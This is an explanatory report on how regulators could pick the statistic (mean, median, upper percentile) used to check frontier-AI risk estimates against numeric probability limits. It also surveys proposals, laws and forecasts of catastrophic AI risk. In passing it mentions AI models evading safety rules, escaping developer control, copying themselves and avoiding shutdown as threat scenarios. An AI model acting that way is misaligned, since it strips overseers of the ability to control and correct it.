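# Choosing the compliance statistic for numeric limits on catastrophic AI risk

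## What has to be settled before anyone can comply with a probability limit?

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood of harm of a given severity, such as one chance in 10,000 per year. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight have used such limits for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration holds that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation regards a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Researchers and some regulators have proposed similar limits for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, where the harms include biological attacks and the loss of human control over AI systems.

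Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare these limits with the capability thresholds that AI companies already use, which limit what a model can do rather than how likely harm is. Companies can test for a capability more easily than they can estimate a risk, but a capability is only a proxy for harm. Koessler et al. therefore recommend that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Their main use would be to help companies set capability thresholds.

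Checking compliance with a risk threshold requires a number to compare with it. Probability estimates for rare disasters usually come as ranges, often very wide ones, so someone has to choose a single number to summarize the range. That number is the compliance statistic. A law that only limited the risk of catastrophe from frontier AI to one chance in 10,000 per year would leave open the choice of statistic, among other matters.

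### What the limit counts

A limit on the probability of catastrophe has to specify how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Regulators commonly set one limit for the risk that a given individual dies and another for the risk that a single event kills many people, and their limits for mass-casualty events vary far more. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the tolerated likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

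Regulators also have to settle whether the limit applies to each scenario separately or to all of them together. US launch regulators used to apply a limit of 30 in a million separately to explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total allowed risk about the same. An AI law that allowed one in 10,000 each for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control would permit roughly three times as much risk as a law that allowed one in 10,000 in total.

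"Per year" is also incomplete. Nuclear regulators count per reactor-year and aviation regulators per flight-hour, but an AI limit could apply to each model, each developer or the whole industry. If 20 models each carried a separate risk of exactly one in 10,000 per year, the yearly risk from all of them would be about one in 500. A twelve-month window suits the business calendar, as Koessler and colleagues observe, yet it could miss a biological weapons programme that takes several years. They also think that the limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, since developers sell their services globally. (The US nuclear safety goals, by contrast, look at people within one mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for societal risk.)

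A law must then define which harms count as caused by a model. Koessler and colleagues start from the legal "but-for" test, under which a model causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, and suggest that a limit might cover only direct effects. Such a limit would include harm done by a criminal using the model but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to it.

For dangers that existed before AI, the limit could apply to the total risk or to the increase that a model brings. If the yearly risk of a devastating cyberattack is one in 1,000 and a model adds one in 20,000, the model complies with a limit of one in 10,000 on added risk, but no model could comply with the same limit on total risk. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer added risk, but they point out that nobody has settled the baseline. It might include the developer's earlier models, its competitors' models,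 or neither. If it included models that competitors were expected to release, each company could excuse a reckless release by saying it expected others to be reckless too.

### Who produces the number

A developer knows its model best but also has the strongest reason to produce a low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could verify companies' estimates, make their own, or require companies to split a scenario into steps and give each step to a different assessor, so that no assessor controls the final result. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe an arrangement in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the risk model, and regulators compare its output with a limit fixed in advance.

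The compliance statistic should be fixed in advance. Koessler and colleagues value risk thresholds partly because a company that has named its limit beforehand cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A company that can still choose between the average and the midpoint of its estimate keeps much of that freedom. Koessler and colleagues handle uncertainty with a "margin of safety", a stricter limit where the harm is grave or irreversible, but somebody still has to decide which statistic must fall below that limit.

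### Chance and ignorance

The need for a summary comes from the difference between two kinds of uncertainty. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. (A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident into steps, assigns each a probability and combines them.) Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in whether an event happens, which remains even if the event's true rate is known. An engineer who knew that a pump fails on average once in 1,000 starts still could not tell whether it would fail on the next one. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true rate, which more knowledge could reduce. With only a handful of recorded failures, the engineer cannot tell whether the rate is one in 300 or one in 3,000, and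 further testing would narrow the range.

A statement such as "one chance in 10,000 per year" already expresses aleatory uncertainty. There is also epistemic uncertainty, because the analysts do not know whether one in 10,000 is the right figure. They therefore give each input to the calculation a probability distribution that shows how strongly they believe in each possible value. A computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the resulting risk, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution of possible values for the yearly risk.

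This procedure captures what Drouin and colleagues call parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers that go into a model. They distinguish it from model uncertainty, where specialists disagree about how to represent a process, such as the behaviour of a reactor's pump seals after a loss of cooling or the errors of human operators. They also describe completeness uncertainty, which comes from what the analysts left out. Analysts can sometimes put an upper bound on a known omission. For unrecognised omissions, Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections, such as safety margins. A statistic cannot make up for these omissions, because it summarises only the risks included in the calculation.

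Touzet and colleagues judge the uncertainty about advanced AI to be largely epistemic. There is little historical data, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and developers have no blueprint of the models' internal structure, which comes from automated optimisation over billions or trillions of variables. Touzet and colleagues expect this to last as long as developers build AI the way they do now.

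### The candidates

Safety regulators have used several conventions for turning an uncertain estimate into a verdict.

- The mean is the probability-weighted average of all the values the risk might have. Many of the US nuclear guidelines call for it.
- The median is the value the true risk is as likely to exceed as to fall below. It stays the same however far the extreme values lie from the middle.
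- A best estimate is one figure calculated from realistic, not deliberately pessimistic, inputs. It need not equal the mean or the median.
- An upper percentile is a value that analysts judge the true risk unlikely to exceed; at the 95th percentile the chance of exceeding it is 5%. In *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), US guidance on contaminated sites, an example decision has this form: assessors end their analysis once they are 95 percent confident that the risk is below the level of concern.
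- A 95/95 criterion is a requirement to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of possible outcomes stay within a limit. The demand for confidence is there because the developer has seen only a sample of the outcomes.
- A prescribed model is a calculation method fixed by the regulator, whose output settles compliance. Developers then argue about whether they applied the method correctly, and the true risk drops out of the dispute.
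- A safety case is a document in which the developer argues from evidence that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. It may contain a probability or do without one. Touzet and colleagues warn that safety cases do not set out to estimate the likelihood of harm, and want risk models to supply them with evidence.

### One estimate, several verdicts

The mean, the median and the 95th percentile of the same distribution can conflict, as a single example shows. Analysts often describe an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution. This is a bell curve drawn on a scale where each step multiplies by ten, so the true value is as likely to be ten times higher than the median as ten times lower. On an ordinary scale, the curve has a long tail to the right. Analysts usually give its width as an error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median.

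Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a paper from the US space agency NASA, list the formulas. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the risk, then

median = exp(μ), mean = exp(μ + σ²/2), error factor = exp(1.645σ).

The mean is thus exp(σ²/2) times the median, and that multiple depends on the error factor alone.

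Suppose a developer's risk estimate has a median of 0.00002 per year, one-fifth of the limit of 0.0001, and an error factor of 10. Then σ is 1.40 and the mean is 2.7 times the median, or about 0.00005. The developer complies if the regulator tests the mean, which is about half the limit. The 95th percentile is ten times the median, or 0.0002, so the developer breaks the law on the same evidence if the regulator tests that instead.

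If the analysts become less certain, and the error factor rises to 100 while the median stays the same, the 95th percentile rises to 0.002. The mean rises to 50 times the median, about 0.001, which is ten times the limit. Only the median still passes. The mean rises so much because it depends mostly on the high values. If the risk is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 100, the mean is about one in 200, and replacing one in a million with one in a billion would barely change it.

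The mean exceeds the 95th percentile when σ²/2 is greater than 1.645σ, which happens when σ is greater than 3.29, or equivalently when the error factor is greater than about 224. A regulator who picked the mean as the lenient option would then have picked the stricter one. The last estimate in the table, with a median of one in 20 million and an error factor of 1,000, is an example.

| Median, per year | Error factor | Mean | 95th percentile | Summaries that pass a limit of 0.0001 |
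|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | Median, mean |
| 0.00002 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.002 | Median |
| 0.00000005 | 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 | Median, 95th percentile |

The mean of a lognormal curve overtakes its 95th percentile at an error factor of exactly 224, but the curve has no upper end and no probability exceeds one. For a probability, the crossover therefore holds only if the median is low enough. If every value above one counts as exactly one, the mean of the last estimate in the table drops by about half, to 0.00017, and still fails. With a median of 0.00002 and an error factor of 224, about half of the mean comes from values above one, and counting those as one brings the mean back below the 95th percentile.

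The error factor is also uncertain. Britton and colleagues write that experts asked for a 5th and a 95th percentile tend to give values closer to the 25th and the 75th, especially for rare events. If the error factor of 10 in the example came from estimates with this bias, the corrected factor would be around 275. The median would not change, but the mean would be far above the limit.

A related problem arises when a reported figure isn't labelled as a mean or a median. Britton and colleagues consider a reported failure rate of 50 per million hours with an error factor of 9. If analysts treat the 50 as the mean, the 95th percentile is 184. If they treat it as the median, the mean is 122 and the 95th percentile is 450. In their hypothetical comparison of two spacecraft designs, this choice alone decided which design had the lower risk. They advise analysts to treat an unlabelled figure as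 the median when building the probability distribution, but this doesn't settle which statistic a regulator should test. A developer that reported a catastrophe risk of "one in 20,000" without naming the statistic would leave the regulator with the same ambiguity.

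## Which numeric limits have been proposed for catastrophic AI risk?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would regard severe risks from their models as intolerable. They could base these thresholds on model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors, and they have mostly used capabilities. Researchers have suggested limits on risk itself, but most of their figures only illustrate what such a limit could look like, and almost none comes with a compliance statistic.

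### Limits that inform and limits that decide

Koessler and colleagues describe the form a risk threshold for AI could take but do not propose figures. For instance, a company might promise that a model will not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. Choosing X and Y requires weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much the cost of safety measures should count and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. Most regulators in other fields seem to have copied limits from each other. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry.

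They want such limits to inform decisions without determining them. In their description, a company whose estimate crossed the limit might have to run another set of in-depth tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto a release. The company might also find that one of its capability thresholds permits more risk than the limit allows, but keep it because it has good reason to distrust the estimate. The choice of compliance statistic matters less under this arrangement, because the board can look at both the mean and the median if the mean is above the limit and the median is below it.

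*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a binding limit, called a risk tolerance. Most of the authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. A company translates its risk tolerance into two measurable thresholds, one for the danger a model poses and one for the strength of the safeguards. If a model reaches the danger threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs, and if they cannot, the company must pause development.

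Their fictional example concerns cyberattacks. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the company must protect it to a specified security level to keep the chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. (The printed sentence says "below $500M", presumably a slip for "above".) A risk model links the 60% to the 1%, using probabilities that experts might supply.

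That link depends on an implicit choice of compliance statistic. Suppose the experts' estimates of the yearly chance of such damage, for a model that scores 60%, have a median of 0.5% and a mean of 2%. A score of 60% is acceptable if the company uses the median but too high if it uses the mean. Once the company has set the threshold at 60%, its staff can compare benchmark scores with it without looking at the probabilities again. The same could happen with the capability thresholds of Koessler and colleagues, who also recommend using risk models to set them.

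Touzet and colleagues, also mostly at SaferAI, leave the level of the limit to policymakers, except for some harms, which they argue are so severe that their probability must be zero. They draw on a survey of five industries, all of which combine probability estimates with pass-or-fail requirements. An aircraft must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. To certify that its submarines are watertight, the US Navy relies on verifiable observations and tests and does not accept probability estimates.

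These precedents support pass-or-fail tests better than a probability of zero, because an aircraft that passes the engine test can still crash. A compliance statistic is also no help with a limit of zero. If analysts give any weight to a catastrophe, the mean is above zero, so a developer would need a proof of safety instead of an estimate. Touzet and colleagues accept that nobody can provide such a proof for current AI, because nobody can list every accident that a general-purpose system might cause, models can find ways around safety rules, and developers cannot test directly for some disasters, such as the loss of control. They call for research into AI systems that developers could prove safe. Until that research succeeds, a limit of zero would in effect ban any model that might be capable of the harm.

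### The figures

Campos and colleagues suggest that companies should, for now, describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability. In their example, the chance that a large language model (the type of AI behind current chatbots) helps someone to damage critical infrastructure must not exceed 10% per year. As a real limit, this would be very loose, because a constant 10% annual risk gives a 65% chance of at least one such attack within ten years.

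In the long term, they would express the limit as probability multiplied by severity. Under that rule, a 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage is as acceptable as a 0.01% chance of $50 billion, because both have an expected loss of $5 million per year. Some regulators reject this equivalence. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear regulator, which limits the yearly probability of an accident to one in 100,000 for 10 deaths, one in 10 million for 100 deaths, and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. If the regulator had kept the product of deaths and probability constant, the last limit would have been one in 10 million.

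Campos and colleagues also treat the limit as a budget that a developer can divide among different capabilities. A company that concentrates on coding might allocate more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other risks. They do not say which statistic the company should add up, but only means are sure to add up correctly. Suppose that a cyberattack scenario and a biological scenario each independently have a 40% chance of carrying a yearly risk of 1%, and otherwise carry none. The median risk of each is zero, so a company that budgets with medians would allocate nothing to either. Yet there is a 64% chance that at least one carries the 1% risk, so the median of the total is 1%. The mean also suits calculations that multiply probability by severity, because the expected loss depends on the average of the possible probabilities.

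In *Affirmative safety* (2024), a group of AI governance researchers propose that developers should have to show regulators that their activities keep risks below acceptable levels, as in what people now usually call a safety case. They offer eight example limits:

| Limit | Categories |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, widespread loss of control, other major national security threats |
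| 1 in 10,000 | Misinformation, bias and discrimination |
| 1 in 1,000 | Concentration of power, economic shock |

These limits have no time unit. If a developer kept a model in service for five years, a yearly limit would allow about five times as much risk as a limit of the same value for the model's whole life. It is also unspecified whether each developer gets its own allowance. If a regulator adopted all eight limits, the total allowed probability could reach about one in 450, with nearly nine-tenths of it coming from the two loosest limits.

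The definitions of the harms are also a problem. The limit for biological weapons applies to the chance that they "lead to a major global security risk". An investigator could not later determine whether a "risk" had happened, so two analysts could disagree about the probability because they had different situations in mind. No statistic can remove this disagreement, but the regulator could resolve it by limiting the chance of a given number of deaths instead. *Affirmative safety* presents its categories and figures as illustrations and leaves the real ones to regulators.

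*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford University, proposes that companies sort AI systems into tiers, such as "acceptable" or "dangerous", each with its own safety measures. It recommends defining the tiers, where possible, as an X% chance of Y harm. In its example, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not, while an 85% chance of relatively insignificant harm is acceptable and a 95% chance is not. It gives no time unit and does not define "serious". The 1% is 1,000 times the strictest limit in *Affirmative safety*, but both sets of figures are examples and describe different harms, so the gap is not evidence that the two groups of authors disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

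Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued in talks and interviews that the limit on the risk of human extinction should be far stricter than the usual nuclear limits because the harm is so much greater. He has mentioned figures around one in 100 million per year.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that humans will lose control of a highly advanced AI. The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the US atomic bomb project. Compton later recalled that he would have stopped the work if the chance of the bomb setting off a runaway reaction that destroyed the Earth had been above about three in a million. Tegmark's request does not set a limit, and companies could report a mean, a median or another statistic.

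### Where the caution goes

Most of these proposals do not specify a statistic, so they need another way to handle uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues build a margin of safety into the limit itself.

A fixed margin of this sort does not grow when the analysts know less, so it works only if the regulator has guessed in advance how uncertain the estimates will be. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the risk below 0.0001 per year and, to be safe, requires the median to be below 0.00001. A developer reports a median of 0.000009, which passes. If the error factor is 10, the 95th percentile is 0.00009, just within the 0.0001 limit. If the error factor is 100, the 95th percentile is 0.0009 and the mean is about 0.00045, both several times that limit, but the developer still passes.

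Caputo and colleagues come closer to solving this. They propose "safety buffers" that are larger in higher tiers and where measurement error is larger, so that systems near a boundary do not end up in a tier that is too low. A buffer equal to the error factor would amount to a test on the 95th percentile because, for an error factor of 10, dividing the limit by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the median by 10. But they give no formula, so a company and its regulator could disagree about the size of the buffer instead of about the statistic.

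Caputo and colleagues also say that where an estimate has "unacceptably large error bars", companies should stop using probabilities and define the tiers by scenarios, or by capabilities if scenarios do not work either. They expect numbers to work best for cybersecurity, because small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones and organisations already report incidents. The severity of a loss of control is much harder to estimate. The rule would therefore remove the numbers from many of the cases where the mean and the median are furthest apart. They do not say how wide the error bars must be for the rule to apply, and a developer whose estimate looks bad would have a reason to call it too uncertain to use.

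Campos and colleagues build some of the caution into the inputs by asking for tests that give an upper bound on what a model can do, so that it does not cross a capability threshold unnoticed. An upper bound makes sense for that purpose, but if the developer combines it with realistic guesses about attackers and defences, the resulting probability is neither a mean nor any particular percentile. It may be well above the developer's best estimate or, if the guesses are too optimistic, still below the true risk.

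Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) wrote *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. It is the only proposal that names statistics, but it applies them to something other than the probability of catastrophe. They argue that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes would give a very broad range and no clear line. Most of the limits they recommend describe capabilities or outcomes. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" to a malicious user than sources such as the internet and scientific literature.

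Researchers can measure this usefulness, called uplift, by giving a task to people with the model and to people without it, and comparing the results. Raman and colleagues offer developers two ways to decide whether uplift is below the threshold. They can check that the mean uplift is below it or that the upper end of the confidence interval is. (A confidence interval is a range that allows for the luck of the draw in who took part.)

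Suppose that people with the model score 5 points higher on average, that the 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 13, and that the threshold is 10 points. The model passes if the mean is compared with the threshold, but fails if the upper end of the interval is. Raman and colleagues say that if the interval overlaps the threshold, the developer should do further work with a larger sample. Four times as many participants would roughly halve the width of the interval. If the average stayed at 5, the interval would then run from about 1 to 9, and the model would pass both tests.

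This works because the developer can recruit more people. However, the interval covers only chance variation in the sample, not the possibility that the volunteers were unlike real terrorists or that a higher score on a planning task would make little difference to the number of attacks. The developer would still have to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the uplift, and a larger trial helps much less with that. The upper end of the interval is always stricter than the mean, so a developer that may pick either has an obvious reason to choose the mean.

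As a further precaution, Raman and colleagues suggest a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) the developer plans to publish, because the developer cannot withdraw them afterwards. They would also let regulators forbid AI in sensitive areas, such as healthcare and lending, where risk estimates are very uncertain, even if the estimated risk is not yet critical.

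### What the law requires

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act and a draft federal bill that Anthropic put forward in autumn 2026 use the same severity thresholds.

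None of the three specifies a probability. "Material" implies that the risk must be more than trivial, but it could mean one in 100 or one in a million. Under the severity threshold, an incident with 51 deaths and one with 50 million both count as catastrophes, so a regulator adding a probability limit would have to decide whether the same number should apply to both.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The threat of fines may discourage companies from writing down a probability, because a promise to keep the risk below one in 10,000 per year would give the state something more definite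 to enforce than a promise to keep it "acceptable". If a company published a numeric limit without a compliance statistic, a court might have to decide whether a risk estimate with a mean above the limit and a median below it violated the framework.

Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Signatories must decide in advance how they will judge whether each systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from these models) is acceptable. They normally do this with measurable tiers, which they define by model capabilities and may supplement with risk estimates. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

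The Code requires signatories to apply these criteria with a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, testers might have missed some of a model's capabilities, or users might find a way around its protections. The Code also calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm, which can be numbers, ranges or words such as "moderate".

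The Code sets no maximum probability and requires only that the margin be appropriate. One company could therefore compare a median with its limit and add a small margin, while another could use a 95th percentile and treat that choice as its margin. Both could argue that they comply, even if the first would fail the second's test. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules, could ask each company to justify its margin, but it could not easily compare their answers without a common statistic.

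### What companies have promised

Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance in terms of probability and severity. Later that year, Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many of their thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

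Those scores come from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, who derived their criteria from Campos and colleagues' framework, so they were grading companies against their own organisation's ideal. They also assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do. A low score does not prove that a framework contains no probability. Still, the overall results suggest that the criteria were not impossible to meet. The median company scored 18%, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. In risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a tolerance, such a company would have scored only 39%, the lowest of the four areas.

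Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. They argue for an explicit tolerance partly because outsiders can see when a company relaxes it. Outsiders can only see this if the company also names the statistic it compares with the tolerance. The estimate from the previous section, with a median of 0.00002 and an error factor of 100, has a mean ten times a limit of 0.0001 and a median one-fifth of that limit. A company that switched from the mean to the median without saying so could release a model that it would previously have held back, without changing its published limit.

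Campos and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until then, they think companies should publish their own and explain any large departure from the norms of other industries. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. Letting companies choose the compliance statistic raises the same conflict of interest as letting them set the limit.

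| Proposal or rule | Number | Compliance statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | None; the form of a limit with the figures left blank | Not named; a stricter limit as a margin of safety |
| Campos and colleagues | Examples: 10% per year for damage to critical infrastructure; 1% per year for $500 million in damage | Not named |
| Touzet and colleagues | Zero for the gravest harms; the rest left to policymakers | Irrelevant at zero; otherwise not named |
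| *Affirmative safety* | Examples: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, depending on the harm; no time unit | Not named |
| Caputo and colleagues | Example: 1% chance of serious harm acceptable, 5% not; no time unit | Not named; a buffer that grows with measurement error |
| Raman and colleagues | No probability; "substantial" uplift | Named for uplift only: the mean, or the upper end of the confidence interval |
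| Stuart Russell | Around 1 in 100 million per year for human extinction | Not named |
| Max Tegmark | No limit; companies to calculate the probability of losing control | Not named |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 people or $1 billion; no probability | Not named |
| EU Code of Practice | None; companies set their own tiers | Not named; an "appropriate" safety margin |

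## How widely do AI risk estimates differ, and how much data could narrow them?

The choice of compliance statistic matters most when estimates are far apart, as they are for catastrophic AI risk. No such catastrophe has happened, so the published figures are based on human judgement. Some come from surveys, in which many AI researchers answer a few questions once. Others come from forecasting studies, in which smaller groups spend weeks reading about a question, arguing about it and revising their answers.

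### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to its report, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), each participant received one of three versions of a question about extinction. The plain version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another covered only outcomes caused by humans' inability to control AI, and a third added a limit of 100 years.

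*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered the plain version. If half of them answered 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27%. This spread comes from disagreement between people who may each be fairly sure of their own answer, unlike the uncertainty in an engineer's estimate of a pump's failure rate.

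The plain version also has no deadline. Nobody can convert a 5% chance of extinction at some unspecified time into a yearly rate, so a regulator could not compare it with a yearly limit using any statistic.

Earlier surveys asked how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be if someone built it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports figures of 10% for a bad outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as extinction, in a 2016 survey of researchers from a leading machine-learning conference. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives medians of 10% and 2% for a similar survey in 2019, in which 11% of respondents were certain that the outcome would be good.

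The choice of respondents can matter as much as the choice of statistic. Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' plain question. Their median answer fell in the 40–60% band, about ten times the AI researchers' median, and their mean was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the self-selected audience, the new wording and more than two years of progress in AI among the likely causes of the difference.

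Researchers' estimates may differ partly because many researchers have not studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) If that were the whole explanation, the estimates of people who spent months on the arguments should end up closer together.

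### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-term questions. They made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and debated them in teams. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the institute paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast.

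The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about one-eighth as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the median probability of extinction by 2100 from all causes at 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

To compare such forecasts with a yearly limit, analysts can assume that the risk is the same every year. A probability P over n years then corresponds to a yearly rate of

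1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applies this conversion to the tournament's forecasts of biological disasters. For AI, with n = 78 years, the experts' 3% becomes about one in 2,600 per year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about one in 20,000 per year.

The participants expected the yearly risk to rise, however. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. These figures imply that the yearly risk after 2050 is more than 500 times the yearly risk before 2030.

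The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Readers commenting on the institute's announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the experts who stayed were those who already took these risks seriously, the tournament exaggerated the gap between the groups.

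The form of the question can also change the answer. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median extinction risk of 5% when the institute asked for a percentage. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was one in 15 million. An employee of the institute thought the format had probably affected experts less, because most of them already had a considered view, but the tournament did not test this.

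Forecasters' accuracy gives a regulator little reason to prefer either the high estimates of AI risk or the low ones, because accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had no correlation with views on long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been resolved by 2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

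### Why discussion did not close the gap

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. They would find this puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but it is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. The second explanation fits the finding that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

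In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, and nine of the 11 "sceptics" were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

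Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The final medians differ by a factor of about 170. The institute picked people from opposite ends of opinion, so this gap doesn't measure disagreement among specialists in general.

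Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the disagreement was not simply a failure to engage, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5.

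The disagreement was largely about timing. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause severe harm within the next 1,000 years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. A few more years of data will not overturn either starting point.

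### Biological risk

Forecasts of biological disasters fit a yearly limit better, because they concern a defined harm in a single year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

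Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. The experts' answers therefore suggest their 0.3% estimate was out of date almost as soon as they gave it. They also thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

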